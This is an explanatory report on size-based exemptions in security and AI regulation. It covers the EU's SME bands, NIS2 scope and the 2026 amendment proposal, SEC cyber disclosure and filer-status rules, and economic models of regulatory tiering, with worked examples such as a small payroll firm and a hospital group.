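# Size-based exemptions in security and AI rules when attackers use AI

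## Why security rules ask less of small organisations

Many laws on computer security and artificial intelligence set lighter duties for small organisations than for large ones, and some leave small organisations out altogether. Legislators do this with a size threshold, which is a number of staff or an amount of turnover, assets or market value below which a rule does not apply or applies less strictly. An exemption removes a duty entirely, while relief makes it lighter, later or cheaper. Both rest on the principle of proportionality, which holds that a duty should fit the risk a firm poses and what the firm can bear.

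The EU's main cybersecurity law, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), or NIS2, requires a hospital group with 3,000 staff to manage its security risks in ten areas, from backups to its suppliers' practices. The group must also warn the national authorities within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident, and accept inspections. A 12-person firm that runs payroll for other businesses has none of these duties. Yet it holds the salaries and bank details of everyone its clients employ, perhaps 5,000 people. If criminals lock its files with ransomware (malicious software that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment) just before payday, those people go unpaid.

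Legislators had reasons for treating the two so differently, but AI may weaken those reasons in two ways. Attackers who use AI can spend less on each target, which may make the payroll firm worth attacking. A small firm can also now run large operations through AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software, accounts and data on someone's behalf. The EU's standard size bands date from 2003.

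### How rules measure size

Lawmakers mostly count staff, turnover (a year's sales) or the balance sheet (the total value of what a firm owns). For companies with traded shares they often use public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. The EU's bands come from the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003):

| Band | Staff | Turnover | Balance sheet |
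|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | fewer than 10 | up to €2 million | up to €2 million |
| Small | fewer than 50 | up to €10 million | up to €10 million |
| Medium | fewer than 250 | up to €50 million | up to €43 million |

The three bands together make up the small and medium-sized enterprises, or SMEs. To fall within a band, a firm has to meet its staff limit and at least one of its two money limits. A firm with 40 staff, €30 million of turnover and a €20 million balance sheet therefore counts as medium-sized, despite its small headcount.

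The European Commission kept headcount as the main criterion and added financial criteria because staff numbers alone do not show a firm's real scale. It did not rely on turnover alone because traders and distributors have far higher turnover than manufacturers. It measures headcount in full-time years of work, so two half-time workers count as one. The count includes owner-managers but not apprentices or software. A firm that belongs to a group must add the group's staff, and a firm changes size band only when it crosses a limit two years in a row.

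American securities regulators judge company size mainly by market value. A company currently counts as a "smaller reporting company", with reduced disclosure duties, if its public float is under $250 million, or if its revenue is under $100 million and its float is under $700 million, according to *SEC Proposed Amendments*, a briefing by the law firm Winstead.

Size thresholds are policy choices, and a single change can move them a long way. In November 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) raised its ceiling for a "small" investment adviser from $25 million to $1 billion in managed assets. The change raised the share of registered advisers that count as small from about 3% to roughly two-thirds, as Almazora (2026) reported in *SEC finalizes $1B small-entity threshold for RIAs*. Small status does not by itself exempt an adviser from any rule, but the SEC must weigh the burden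 on small advisers when it writes new ones.

### Four ways to scale a duty

The bluntest way to ask less of small organisations is to exclude them. NIS2 covers medium-sized and larger firms in its listed sectors and leaves out most smaller ones. It still covers some kinds of provider at any size, such as those that run public communications networks, and any firm that is a country's only supplier of an essential service.

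A regulator can also apply a rule to a firm but supervise it less closely. NIS2 sorts the firms it covers into essential and important entities, partly by size. Supervisors may inspect an essential entity before anything has gone wrong, but an important one only after some sign of an infringement. Important entities also need not keep systematic records to prove that they comply. Both classes must take the same basic security measures, but important entities are less likely to be checked.

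The mildest concession to small organisations is extra time to comply. An SEC proposal of May 2026, summarised in the fact sheet *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), would give companies with assets of $35 million or less another 30 days to file annual reports and another five to file quarterly ones. These companies would still have to file, though the proposal would also reduce what they must disclose.

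The last method adjusts duties to each firm instead of setting a threshold. NIS2 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and authorities judge what is proportionate by the firm's exposure to risk, its size, the likelihood and severity of incidents, and the cost of the measures. A clause like this avoids a sudden jump in duties at 50 staff, but it leaves the firm to work out what "appropriate" means, and a small firm may have to pay a consultant to find out.

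### The four reasons

Cost is the reason with the most theory behind it. Part of the cost of obeying a rule, called the fixed cost of compliance, does not shrink with the size of the firm. Suppose a security rule costs any firm €60,000 a year: someone to read the rule and follow its changes, written policies, a yearly test, and a person on call who can file a report within 24 hours. That is 2% of turnover for the payroll firm if it turns over €3 million, and 0.02% for the hospital group if it turns over €300 million.

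Those figures understate the hospital's costs, because it has more laptops to protect and more people to train. Adding €300 for each member of staff brings the payroll firm's bill to €63,600, or 2.1% of turnover, and the hospital's to €960,000, or 0.32%. The gap in cost as a share of turnover narrows from a hundredfold to less than sevenfold, which is still large.

*Does Size Matter?* (2004), law professor Bradford's economic analysis of small-business exemptions, explains why compliance costs small firms proportionately more. Reading a regulation takes as long in a small firm as in a large one, and a company writes a job description once, whether it hires one assistant or ten. Large firms can give the paperwork to a specialist, while in small firms the owner often does it, more slowly. Contractors can partly offset this disadvantage by developing one compliant system and selling it to many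 small clients, as American pension providers did with standardised plans. Bradford noted that firms reporting their own compliance costs have a motive to exaggerate, but he found that most studies, using quite different methods, agreed that small firms bear proportionately higher costs.

Legislators also assume that a small firm's failure harms fewer people. The figures support this assumption for investors' losses. Under the SEC's proposal, the 19% of public companies left under the full rules would hold 93.5% of all public float. Size is a weaker guide to harm in cybersecurity, because the people hurt by a breach (an incident in which data are confirmed to have been disclosed) are often customers of the breached firm's customers. A breach at the 12-person payroll firm can harm 5,000 people, while one at a manufacturer with 400 staff and no consumer data might harm hardly anyone outside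 the company.

Supervisors also have limited capacity. The EESC's *Omnibus on small mid-caps*, a page from an EU advisory committee, puts the number of SMEs in the EU at roughly 26 million, against about 38,000 firms in the next size category up. If an inspector visited one firm every working day, or about 220 a year, yearly visits to every SME would take about 118,000 inspectors. No government proposes that, and most SMEs work outside the sectors that matter for security. Still, EU legislators cited the load on authorities as well as on firms when they gave important entities lighter supervision.

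The remaining reason is that small firms are thought to be less attractive to attackers, because they have less to steal and less to extort. That is a sensible guess about targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks the victim first, but a poor one about opportunistic attacks, which hit whoever turns out to be vulnerable. NIS2's legislators wrote in its preamble that small and medium-sized firms are increasingly the target of supply chain attacks because their defences are weaker, and that these attacks can spread to the larger firms they supply. They still excluded most small firms, and asked governments to offer them guidance and assistance. The exclusion therefore probably rests on cost and supervision rather than on a belief that attackers ignore small firms.

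Some relief is granted for entirely different reasons. The SEC wants its 2026 proposal to encourage more companies to go public and stay public. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, wrote to the SEC objecting that the proposal would make reduced disclosure the permanent default for about 81% of companies, no longer tied to the size and newness that had justified it.

### The theory of regulatory tiering

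Economists call it tiering when rules set lighter requirements for smaller firms. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, modelled a regulator that taxes firms for the harm they do to others. In the model, collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money, and firms differ in size because some have better managers than others. Brock and Evans found that when the cost of compliance per unit of output falls as a firm grows, a tiered rule can, under certain circumstances, be "Pareto-superior" to a uniform one, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses. They also suggested improvements to the tiering schemes then in force.

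Bradford's version needs only school algebra. Let a rule cost each firm a fixed amount F plus an amount *a* for each unit of size, and let it prevent harm worth *b* for each unit of size. Regulating a firm of size S is worthwhile if *b*S is greater than F + *a*S. It follows that the regulator should exempt every firm smaller than

S = F / (*b* − *a*).

With the fixed cost of €60,000 and the €300 per head from above, a rule that prevents €1,500 of harm a year for each member of staff would break even at 60,000 / 1,200, or 50 staff. This matches the EU's line between small and medium firms only because of the choice of €1,500. The formula also shows what would move the threshold. If attacks on everyone became worse and the rule prevented €3,000 of harm per head, the break-even size would fall to about 22. If instead software cut the fixed cost to €12,000 and the other figures stayed the same,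 it would fall to 10.

Richard Pierce, a law professor, argued that small firms should not get special treatment because they cause more than their share of the harm that regulation is meant to prevent. Bradford accepted this for the sake of argument and assumed that the harm prevented per unit of size is highest among the smallest firms. An exemption is still worthwhile below some size, because the benefit of regulating a firm shrinks towards zero as the firm gets smaller, while the fixed cost does not. This is correct, but it is a weak argument for exemptions because the break-even point might be ten staff, or two, and then hardly any real firm would qualify.

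He also counted the costs of exemptions. Officials must enforce the size threshold, firms must work out whether they are exempt, and some firms stay small to remain exempt. Each of these costs lowers the size below which an exemption makes sense, and together they may mean that no firm should be exempt. He rejected the most popular political argument for exemptions, that a rule would drive small firms out of business. In his view, a firm should comply or close if regulating it prevents more harm than it costs.

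Kaplow (2019) argues in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm partly because the exemption steers harmful activity towards them. If a hospital group hands its payroll to a 12-person contractor, for example, the data of 3,000 people moves from a regulated firm to an unregulated one. NIS2 partly addresses this by making the hospital responsible for the security of its direct suppliers.

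This reasoning assumes that size is measured the right way. Bradford argues that the measure should be whatever the rule's benefits grow with, such as hours worked for a minimum wage or emissions for a pollution law. Where that is hard to observe, a regulator may use a stand-in such as sales, provided the two move closely together. For a payroll bureau, the natural measure would be the number of people it pays. Staff numbers are a stand-in for that, and whether they still track the harm is an empirical question.

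### Three claims inside the word "equalise"

People who think AI has made size thresholds outdated often say that it equalises the threat. This can mean three things, each of which weakens the case for scaling rules to an organisation's size in a different way.

AI lets attackers use the same tools against organisations of any size. An attacker who once kept carefully researched emails and custom code for hospitals can now afford to use them on a payroll bureau. This weakens the argument that small firms are unattractive targets, because attacking them costs less, but a hospital is still worth more to an attacker. The change may even strengthen the argument that small firms need lighter rules because security has fixed costs. A small firm facing the same tools needs defences nearly as good as the hospital's, which raises the costs that do not shrink with the firm's size.

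If attackers hit the same number of small and large firms per thousand each year, weaker rules for small firms can't be justified by saying that attackers are less interested in them. But the share of victims that are small doesn't show whether the rates are equal, because small firms far outnumber large ones. Suppose there are 990 small firms and 10 large ones, and attackers hit a tenth of the small firms and half of the large ones. Small firms then make up 99 of the 104 victims, about 95%, although a large firm is five times as likely to be attacked.

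The strongest claim is that small and large organisations have the same expected harm, which is the chance of a breach in a year multiplied by the damage a breach does, including damage to other people. This claim would undercut the belief that a small firm's failure harms fewer people, but an equal attack rate does not establish it. If the payroll firm and the hospital group each face a one-in-ten chance of a breach each year, and a breach costs €360,000 at the payroll firm and €90 million at the hospital group, their expected annual harms are €36,000 and €9 million.

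If the security rule halves the expected harm, it saves €18,000 a year at the payroll firm but costs €63,600, so exempting the firm is right. The rule would break even if a breach there did about €1.27 million of damage, which is three and a half times the assumed figure and roughly €250 for each of the 5,000 people on its clients' payrolls. Critics of the thresholds therefore don't need to show that a breach at a small firm could do as much damage as the €90 million one at the hospital. The damage depends on what the firm holds and what its systems can do, and AI agents could increase both without adding to its headcount.

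Even if all three claims are true, compliance still has a fixed cost and inspectors are still in short supply. The case for asking less of small organisations would be weaker if compliance cost less or if each inspector could supervise more organisations. AI might bring about either change, but showing this would take separate evidence about defenders and regulators.

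## NIS2: which firms the EU's cybersecurity directive leaves out

NIS2 does not cover the 12-person payroll firm because the firm is too small. Payroll is also not one of the activities the directive covers, so a payroll bureau with 400 staff would probably be left out too. Lowering the size threshold would not help the 5,000 people whose bank details the firm holds, because it would add only small firms in sectors that NIS2 already lists.

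A 40-person company that manages other organisations' computers is a better example of a firm excluded by size alone. Suppose it has a turnover of €6 million and holds the administrator passwords of 150 clients, including several clinics and a water utility. NIS2 calls such a business a managed service provider and lists it in one of its most critical sectors. The company is exempt, but it would have to comply if it had 50 staff.

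### Sector, then size

NIS2 is a directive, so it binds EU governments, which must then write it into national law for firms. Whether a firm is covered depends first on its sector. Annex I lists eleven sectors of high criticality: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, IT management for other firms, public administration, and space. Annex II adds seven: post and couriers, waste management, chemicals, food, some kinds of manufacturing, digital providers such as online marketplaces, and research.

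Each annex lists specific types of firm in its sectors. A courier company counts as a postal service if it handles at least one step of delivery, such as sorting, but a transport company that handles none of those steps does not. A payroll bureau fits none of the types, though it might count as a managed service provider if it also ran its clients' computer systems.

Article 2 also applies a size test, covering firms that are at least medium-sized under the EU's 2003 bands. A firm outgrows the small band when it reaches 50 staff or when its turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. The 40-person IT company could therefore grow its turnover from €6 million to €30 million and stay exempt if its balance sheet stayed at €10 million or less.

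NIS2 does not apply one of the 2003 rules, which normally denies SME status to a firm if public bodies control a quarter or more of it. A 20-person water company owned by a town can therefore still count as small.

### Firms that NIS2 covers at any size

Some firms of the listed types have to comply however small they are, because of the service they provide. They include providers of public communications networks and services, trust service providers (which supply electronic signatures, for example), registries that run top-level domains such as .fr, and providers of the domain name system (DNS), which turns website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Regardless of size, the directive also covers firms that sell domain registrations, central government bodies, and operators that a government has designated as critical under a sister directive on physical resilience.

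A government can also apply NIS2 to a small firm that is the country's only supplier of an essential service, or that has particular importance for its region or sector. It can do the same if disruption to the firm could cause systemic risk or significantly affect public safety, public security or public health.

So NIS2 already has a test based on harm as well as one based on size. The IT company's government could bring it under the directive if a failure there would shut down enough clinics. But officials would first have to find the company and learn who its clients are, and exempt firms have no duty to register with them.

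### Essential or important

Article 3 then sorts the firms in scope into two classes. A firm of a type listed in Annex I is essential if it is larger than medium-sized, meaning that it has at least 250 staff, or both a turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million. DNS providers, top-level domain registries and officially approved ("qualified") trust service providers are essential at any size. Telecoms providers are essential if they are medium-sized or larger. Governments can also classify individual firms as essential for the reasons of harm described above.

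Nearly all other firms in scope are important entities. A firm's category does not always follow its size. A carmaker with 100,000 staff is by default only an important entity, because vehicle manufacturing is in Annex II, while a DNS provider with eight staff is essential.

### What covered firms have to do

Both classes have the same core duties. A firm's management must approve its security measures, oversee them and take training, and can be held liable if the firm falls short. The measures have to cover ten areas:

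- risk analysis and security policies
- handling incidents
- backups, recovery and crisis management
- the security of suppliers
- buying, developing and maintaining systems safely
- checking whether the measures work
- basic good practice and staff training
- cryptography
- staff security, access control and keeping track of equipment
- multi-factor authentication and secure communications

Article 21's proportionality clause determines how far a firm must go in each area. Authorities have to consider the firm's size, the cost of the measures and how severe an incident would be, including its "societal and economic impact", so harm to other people counts. An IT company with 60 staff and 150 clients could therefore face stricter demands than a food producer with 60 staff. The 40-person IT company faces no such demands, however many clients it has, because authorities weigh these factors only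 for firms already in scope.

Covered firms must also report significant incidents, meaning those that have caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the firm, or considerable damage to others. If the hospital group discovers at 8 a.m. on a Monday that ransomware has locked its patient records, it must send an early warning by 8 a.m. on Tuesday, saying whether it suspects a crime and whether the incident could spread across borders. By 8 a.m. on Thursday, 72 hours after the discovery, it must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact. Within a month of that notification, it must send a final report with the likely cause and the remedies. If the incident is still going on then, the group must send a progress report instead, and the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

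Firms that report an incident also get help. The national incident response team must send initial feedback, within 24 hours where possible, along with advice on limiting the damage if the firm asks for it. Exempt firms may report voluntarily under Article 30, but authorities can deal with compulsory reports first.

Essential entities face regular audits and higher fines. Under Article 34, the maximum fine for an essential entity must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an important entity, the figures are €7 million or 1.4%.

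The fixed amounts matter most to the smallest firms in scope. For a firm with €12 million in turnover, a €7 million fine would be 58% of a year's sales. Authorities must keep fines proportionate, so no such firm should expect to pay that much, but a firm deciding whether to hire its fiftieth employee has reason to consider the maximum.

### Why the legislators chose size

The 2016 directive that NIS2 replaced left each government to decide which firms were operators of essential services, and governments did this very differently. According to the preamble to the adopted text, the Council of the EU's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), legislators wanted a uniform size criterion to end these differences and give firms legal certainty.

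There is another reason to exempt firms by size besides the four usual ones. A headcount is easy to check, and firms in Lisbon and Helsinki can apply the same number without waiting for an official's judgement.

The legislators did not cite a lower threat to small firms as a reason for the rule. In Recital 56 of *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, they warned of supply chain attacks on SMEs and wrote that some SMEs face "an increased level of threat, such as ransomware". They wanted governments to help, for example by providing a contact point for SMEs and offering the smallest firms services such as website configuration. Governments should also "strive to ensure" that excluded firms reach a high level of security.

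Evidence that AI makes small firms more attractive to attackers would therefore show that the drawbacks of a convenient, uniform size rule have grown since 2022, but it would not refute the official case for the rule. Legislators left room for that argument in Recital 140 of *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, which calls on the Commission to assess the relevance of firms' size whenever it reviews the directive. Article 40 sets the first review for October 2027.

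### One rule, 27 versions

National laws still differ despite the uniform size criterion. Many governments missed the October 2024 deadline for national laws. Germany's law took effect only on 6 December 2025, and some countries had still not finished in May 2026, according to *NIS-2 Amendments* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom. Governments may also go beyond the directive and choose whether to include local authorities and educational institutions.

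Whether NIS2 covers a firm can depend heavily on how a country counts its size, as in Hungary. A firm in a group must include the group's figures, so a subsidiary with 20 staff can count as large. NIS2's preamble lets governments leave out the parent's figures where including them would be disproportionate, particularly if the subsidiary's computer systems and services are independent of the parent.

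On 6 January 2026 Hungary narrowed its NIS2 law. According to Bálint, writing for the law firm CMS, firms that used to exceed the thresholds only because of linked companies may now be exempt. To be covered, a firm must itself have at least 50 staff, or at least €10 million in both turnover and balance sheet. But linked companies' figures still matter for firms that count as medium-sized under Hungary's SME law.

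Read literally, the exemption oddly covers a 20-person subsidiary of a 5,000-person group but not an identical subsidiary of a 120-person group, which counts as medium-sized because of its group's figures. As Bálint describes it, the exemption depends on the figures alone, so the first subsidiary is exempt even if it shares its parent's network. Newly exempt firms can leave the register but do not get back the supervision fees they have paid.

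### How the directive reaches exempt firms

NIS2 affects many exempt firms through their customers, because covered firms must address security risks from their direct suppliers. Article 21 requires them to consider each supplier's particular vulnerabilities, the quality of its products and its security practices, including how securely it develops software. If the clinics and the water utility are in scope, they must therefore consider the security of the IT company that holds their passwords.

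Many covered firms send their suppliers questionnaires, each in its own format. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) acknowledges that answering the same questions repeatedly in different forms can be a significant burden. If 15 of the IT company's clients are in scope and each sends a yearly form that takes two working days to complete, the company spends 30 working days a year on forms. The time spent rises with the number of covered clients, however small the company is, and an exemption from NIS2 does not reduce it.

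Pressure from customers also only partly replaces regulation. The IT company's other 135 clients have no duty to check its security. For clients that do, the duty does not clearly extend beyond direct suppliers, so a subcontractor that monitors the IT company's servers at night may never receive a questionnaire. If attackers get into the IT company, it does not have to warn the national authorities, although its contracts can require it to warn its clients.

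A payroll firm whose only clients are restaurants and small shops would face no pressure from NIS2. If it also took on the hospital group's payroll, the hospital would have to examine the firm's security. The restaurants' staff would probably benefit too, since the firm is unlikely to run a separate, less secure system for them.

### The Commission's proposal of January 2026

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed changes that would make NIS2 lighter for many firms. The proposal would add a category between SMEs and large firms, the small mid-cap, for firms with fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Each figure is three times the SME limit. In talks on a separate package of relief for small mid-caps, the Council of the EU listed their maximum size as the main open issue.

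Under the proposal, a firm of a type listed in Annex I would normally be classed as essential only if it were larger than a small mid-cap. This would lower compliance costs for about 22,500 companies, according to *Easing the NIS2 Burden*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Commission's total for all the changes is 28,700 companies, of which 6,200 are micro or small.

Those 6,200 firms must be ones that NIS2 now covers despite their size. Most are presumably DNS providers, which the Commission wants to bring under the ordinary size rule. The table shows how the changes would affect some hypothetical firms.

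| Firm | Under current law | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital group, 3,000 staff | essential | essential |
| Clinic operator, 400 staff, €70 million turnover | essential | important |
| Food producer, 3,000 staff | important | important |
| DNS provider, 8 staff | essential | exempt |
| IT company, 40 staff, €6 million turnover | exempt | exempt |
| Payroll firm, 12 staff | exempt | exempt |

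The clinic operator would keep all its security and reporting duties. Morrison Foerster notes that the new category mainly changes supervision. The operator would no longer face regular audits, and its maximum fine would fall. Its savings would depend on how much of its spending goes to proving compliance rather than to security itself.

The DNS provider's position would change far more, from the most closely supervised class to no duties at all. The Commission justifies this by its target of cutting administrative costs by 25% overall and 35% for SMEs, and does not argue that small DNS providers have become less risky. Eight people can run DNS for a few local businesses or for thousands of companies, and the ordinary size rule treats both alike. Governments could still bring a provider serving thousands of companies back under the directive by designating it as critical to the country or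 sector.

At present, a firm of 200 people with solar panels on its roof can count as an electricity producer. The Commission has proposed covering only producers that can generate more than one megawatt across all their sites and also meet the size rule. Generating capacity is the kind of measure Bradford recommended, since the damage an attacker can do to the grid grows with it.

Some of the proposed changes would add obligations. Providers of the EU's digital identity wallets, which people will use to prove who they are and to share official documents, would count as essential at any size because an incident could have a broad impact. The same would apply to providers of the equivalent wallets for businesses, and to owners, managers and operators of strategic infrastructure with both civilian and military uses. The proposal would also cover operators of submarine data cables that NIS2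 currently leaves out.

Covered firms would also have to report whether they had detected ransomware, how it got in and what they had done about it. If the authorities asked, a firm hit by a significant attack would have to disclose any ransom it had paid. Exempt firms have no duty to report, so the new data would include little about attacks on firms with fewer than 50 staff. A review of the size rule would need that information.

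Other parts of the proposal are meant to make compliance cheaper without exempting anyone. Governments could no longer add their own requirements where the Commission sets detailed technical ones, so a firm in five countries would have fewer sets of rules to deal with. If a firm obtained a European security certificate, authorities could not audit it further on the points the certificate covered. The Commission would also publish guidelines on how much covered firms should ask of their suppliers and in what format. These would only be recommendations, so the IT company would benefit from them only if its clients followed them.

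The Commission warns that attackers increasingly target firms in critical sectors and that state attackers use AI "to further scale and optimise their attacks", yet it proposes less supervision for thousands of those firms. It argues that simpler rules free up money and staff for actual security. That may be true of a firm that spends heavily on paperwork, but a firm that protects itself only because it expects an audit would probably do less under lighter supervision.

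The European Parliament's official summary, *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026), describes the proposal as a response to complaints from governments and businesses about complexity and overlapping rules. The proposal refers readers to the impact assessment for its companion, a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps* reported that Parliament's research service found this assessment made a strong case for reform but left several analytical gaps.

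### Where the proposal stands

Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must both agree to the proposal. According to a progress note from the Council of the EU (2026), Markéta Gregorová, a Green member, is steering it in Parliament's industry, research and energy committee, and it is among the priorities in a roadmap signed alongside the EU leaders' meeting in Cyprus on 24 April 2026.

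The latest step listed in BILL's legislative tracker, *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures*, dates from 9 June 2026, when Parliament was still preparing its first-reading position. Governments would have 12 months to change their laws once the new directive was in force, so even if Parliament and the Council had adopted it that day, the changes would not have been due until summer 2027. The 2022 rules therefore still apply in December 2026, and the eight-person DNS provider remains an essential entity.

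A separate bill, the Digital Omnibus, has moved further. Proposed by the Commission in November 2025, it would let firms report an incident once, through a portal run by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, instead of separately under each law. The governments agreed their position on the bill on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents that position as simplifying data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) described it as a negotiating position, so the details could still change. A single portal would cut part of the fixed cost of compliance for every covered firm, which would lower Bradford's break-even size.

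## The SEC's cyber rules and their easier terms for smaller companies

Unlike NIS2, which protects people who depend on a service, the SEC's main cyber rules protect shareholders. In *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a rule it has proposed, the SEC explains that a company must file regular public reports if it has securities listed on an exchange, has widely held shares, or has sold securities in a registered public offering. Its line of business does not matter. An American payroll firm could grow to 10,000 staff and still have no duties under these rules if it stayed privately held.

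The SEC sorts reporting companies mainly by public float because it treats float as a sign of how closely the market follows a company and expects companies with a large float to be able to afford more reporting. This can give different results from the EU's size bands. A biotech company with 40 staff, no sales and a float of $3 billion belongs in the SEC's top class once it has reported for a year, but it would be a small firm in the EU. A family-owned manufacturer with 10,000 staff has no public float, though the EU would class it as large.

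Public float is the kind of measure Bradford recommended for a rule about investors, since the amount investors can lose grows with the value of their shares. It is a much weaker measure of the damage a breach could do to anyone else.

### Four business days and a yearly account

Rules the SEC adopted in July 2023 require public companies to report serious cyber incidents soon after they happen and to describe their security arrangements once a year.

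Companies report an incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form American companies use to announce important events between their regular reports. A company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. It can leave out technical details that would hamper its response, and the US Attorney General can delay publication on grounds of national security or public safety.

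The four business days start when the company decides the incident is material, not when it discovers the attack. If the hospital group were American and listed, found ransomware on a Monday and decided on Thursday that the incident was material, its Form 8-K would be due the following Wednesday, nine days after the discovery. NIS2 would have required a first warning by the first Tuesday. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but it still has more time than a European hospital. However, a NIS2 warning goes to the authorities, while anyone can read a Form 8-K, including the attackers.

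Companies give the yearly account in their annual reports under Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main list of what they must disclose outside their financial statements. A company must describe how it identifies and manages material cyber risks, whether it checks on outside service providers, how its board oversees the risks and which managers are responsible. It must also say whether cyber threats have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to.

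Item 106 asks a company to describe its processes for managing cyber risk, "if any", so a company with none can comply by saying so. A firm covered by NIS2, by contrast, has to take measures in all ten areas. The fixed cost of the SEC's rules is therefore mostly for writing, legal review and having someone available to judge an incident quickly.

### Extra time instead of an exemption

When the SEC consulted on the 2023 rules, some commenters asked it to exempt smaller reporting companies. These made up 48.6% of the companies filing reports in 2024, so an exemption would have excluded nearly half of all public companies.

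The SEC refused to exempt smaller companies in its 2023 adopting release. It said that they face significant cyber risks and that an incident can do outsized damage to their business, so their investors need the information too. It added that it had already simplified the rules for companies of every size, for example by dropping a plan to make them disclose which directors had cyber expertise.

Smaller reporting companies had 180 extra days before they had to start reporting incidents, so they started on 15 June 2024 and other companies on 18 December 2023. They got no extra time for the yearly account, which every company had to include in its annual report for any financial year ending on or after 15 December 2023. The extra time has now run out, and a listed company with 15 staff has the same four days to report an incident as Microsoft.

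The SEC considered how an incident affects the investors in the company attacked. By that measure, a small firm's failure can do more harm than a large firm's, contrary to the usual assumption. An attack that costs $5 million would be minor for shareholders of a company worth $50 billion but disastrous for those of a company worth $20 million.

### How materiality adjusts to size

The 2023 rules require companies to report only material incidents, so whether a company must report depends partly on its size, even though the rules set no size threshold. Suppose ransomware costs two listed companies $2 million each. One has $40 million in yearly revenue, so the loss equals 5% of its sales and it probably has to file. The other has $20 billion in yearly revenue, so the loss equals 0.01% of its sales and it probably doesn't have to file, unless the attack also seriously damaged its reputation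 or customer relationships, or exposed it to lawsuits. The SEC expects companies to weigh those effects as well as the financial loss.

This is not relief in the ordinary sense, since small companies must disclose some incidents that large ones may keep private. Their burden is lighter only because they have fewer systems and so fewer incidents to assess. When an incident happens, a manager and probably an outside lawyer must quickly decide whether it is material, and neither will cost less because the company is small.

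Companies have also found the materiality test hard to apply. Some filed under Item 1.05 before they had decided whether an incident was material, and in May 2024 the head of the SEC's corporation finance division asked them to use a different item for such incidents.

If AI is changing the threat, a materiality test has one advantage over a fixed threshold such as 50 staff or $250 million, which stays the same until someone votes to change it. If attackers using AI start to do serious damage to small listed companies, more of those companies will have to file without any change to the SEC's rule.

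The drawback is that the test covers only harm that matters to investors. A retailer with $100 billion in sales could lose the personal data of two million customers, spend $30 million on the clean-up (0.03% of sales) and reasonably conclude that the incident was not material, even if it harmed those customers.

### Customer data at financial firms

The SEC protects customers more directly through Regulation S-P, its privacy rule for brokers, investment funds, investment advisers registered with it, and transfer agents, which keep the records of who owns a company's shares. In May 2024 the SEC amended the rule to require firms to have a written programme for responding to breaches. If someone has gained unauthorised access to customers' sensitive information, or probably has, the firm must tell those customers as soon as practicable and within 30 days. It need not tell them if it investigates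 and concludes that the information is unlikely to be used in a way that causes substantial harm or inconvenience.

Firms must also oversee service providers that handle customer information and make sure those providers report breaches to them within 72 hours. If the 40-person IT company were American and looked after a stockbroker's systems, this rule would affect it through its client, much as NIS2 affects it through the clinics.

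The amendments to Regulation S-P differ by firm size only in their starting dates. Larger entities had until 3 December 2025 to comply, and smaller ones until 3 June 2026. An adviser counted as larger if it managed at least $1.5 billion, and a fund if its group had at least $1 billion in net assets. Brokers and transfer agents counted as larger unless they met the SEC's definition of a small entity. On that timetable, every firm under the rule has had the same duties since June 2026. *A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (Haughey, 2026) mentions no later change to Regulation S-P. This is weak evidence that the dates stayed the same, because the summary, by a corporate lawyer, covers proposals affecting public companies, and the SEC can postpone a starting date without a new proposal.

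Assets under management are a rough guide to how many people a breach would hurt. An adviser with $1.4 billion might serve 100 rich families, or 20,000 savers with $70,000 each. Either adviser would get the extra six months, although a breach at the second would expose 200 times as many customers. Some other American rules count customers instead.

The SEC's November 2026 decision to classify advisers with up to $1 billion in assets as small does not change the threshold in Regulation S-P, which is set separately. Most advisers with less than about $100 million in assets register with a state instead of the SEC, so Regulation S-P does not apply to them, though other federal privacy rules do.

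### The filer-status proposal of May 2026

The SEC's proposal of 19 May 2026 would give the smallest companies extra time to file and change the size classes for public companies. Large accelerated filers, which have the fullest duties, are currently companies with a public float of at least $700 million. The proposal would raise that threshold to $2 billion and abolish the smaller reporting company category. Every company below the new threshold would become a non-accelerated filer and could use the shorter disclosures now available to smaller reporting companies and recently listed companies. This group would include 4,825 of the 5,976 companies in the SEC's data, or about 80%.

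The SEC argues for a new threshold of $2 billion because the old one now covers a much larger share of companies. When the SEC chose $700 million in 2005, the threshold covered about 18% of companies and nearly 95% of total public float. Share prices rose while the threshold did not change, so by 2024 it covered 35.4% of companies and 98.8% of the float. Raising it to $2 billion would reduce the share of companies to 19.2%. Any limit set in money tightens this way unless someone updates it, while headcount limits avoid this problem but have others. The EU's turnover limits date from 2003.

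Some very large companies would also get small-company treatment. Under the proposal, a company could not become a large accelerated filer until it had filed reports for five years, however valuable it was. Using the SEC's figures, Perry, Walsh and colleagues (2026) report in *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* that 20.7% of companies would be large accelerated filers without that condition. The condition would keep about 90 companies out of that class.

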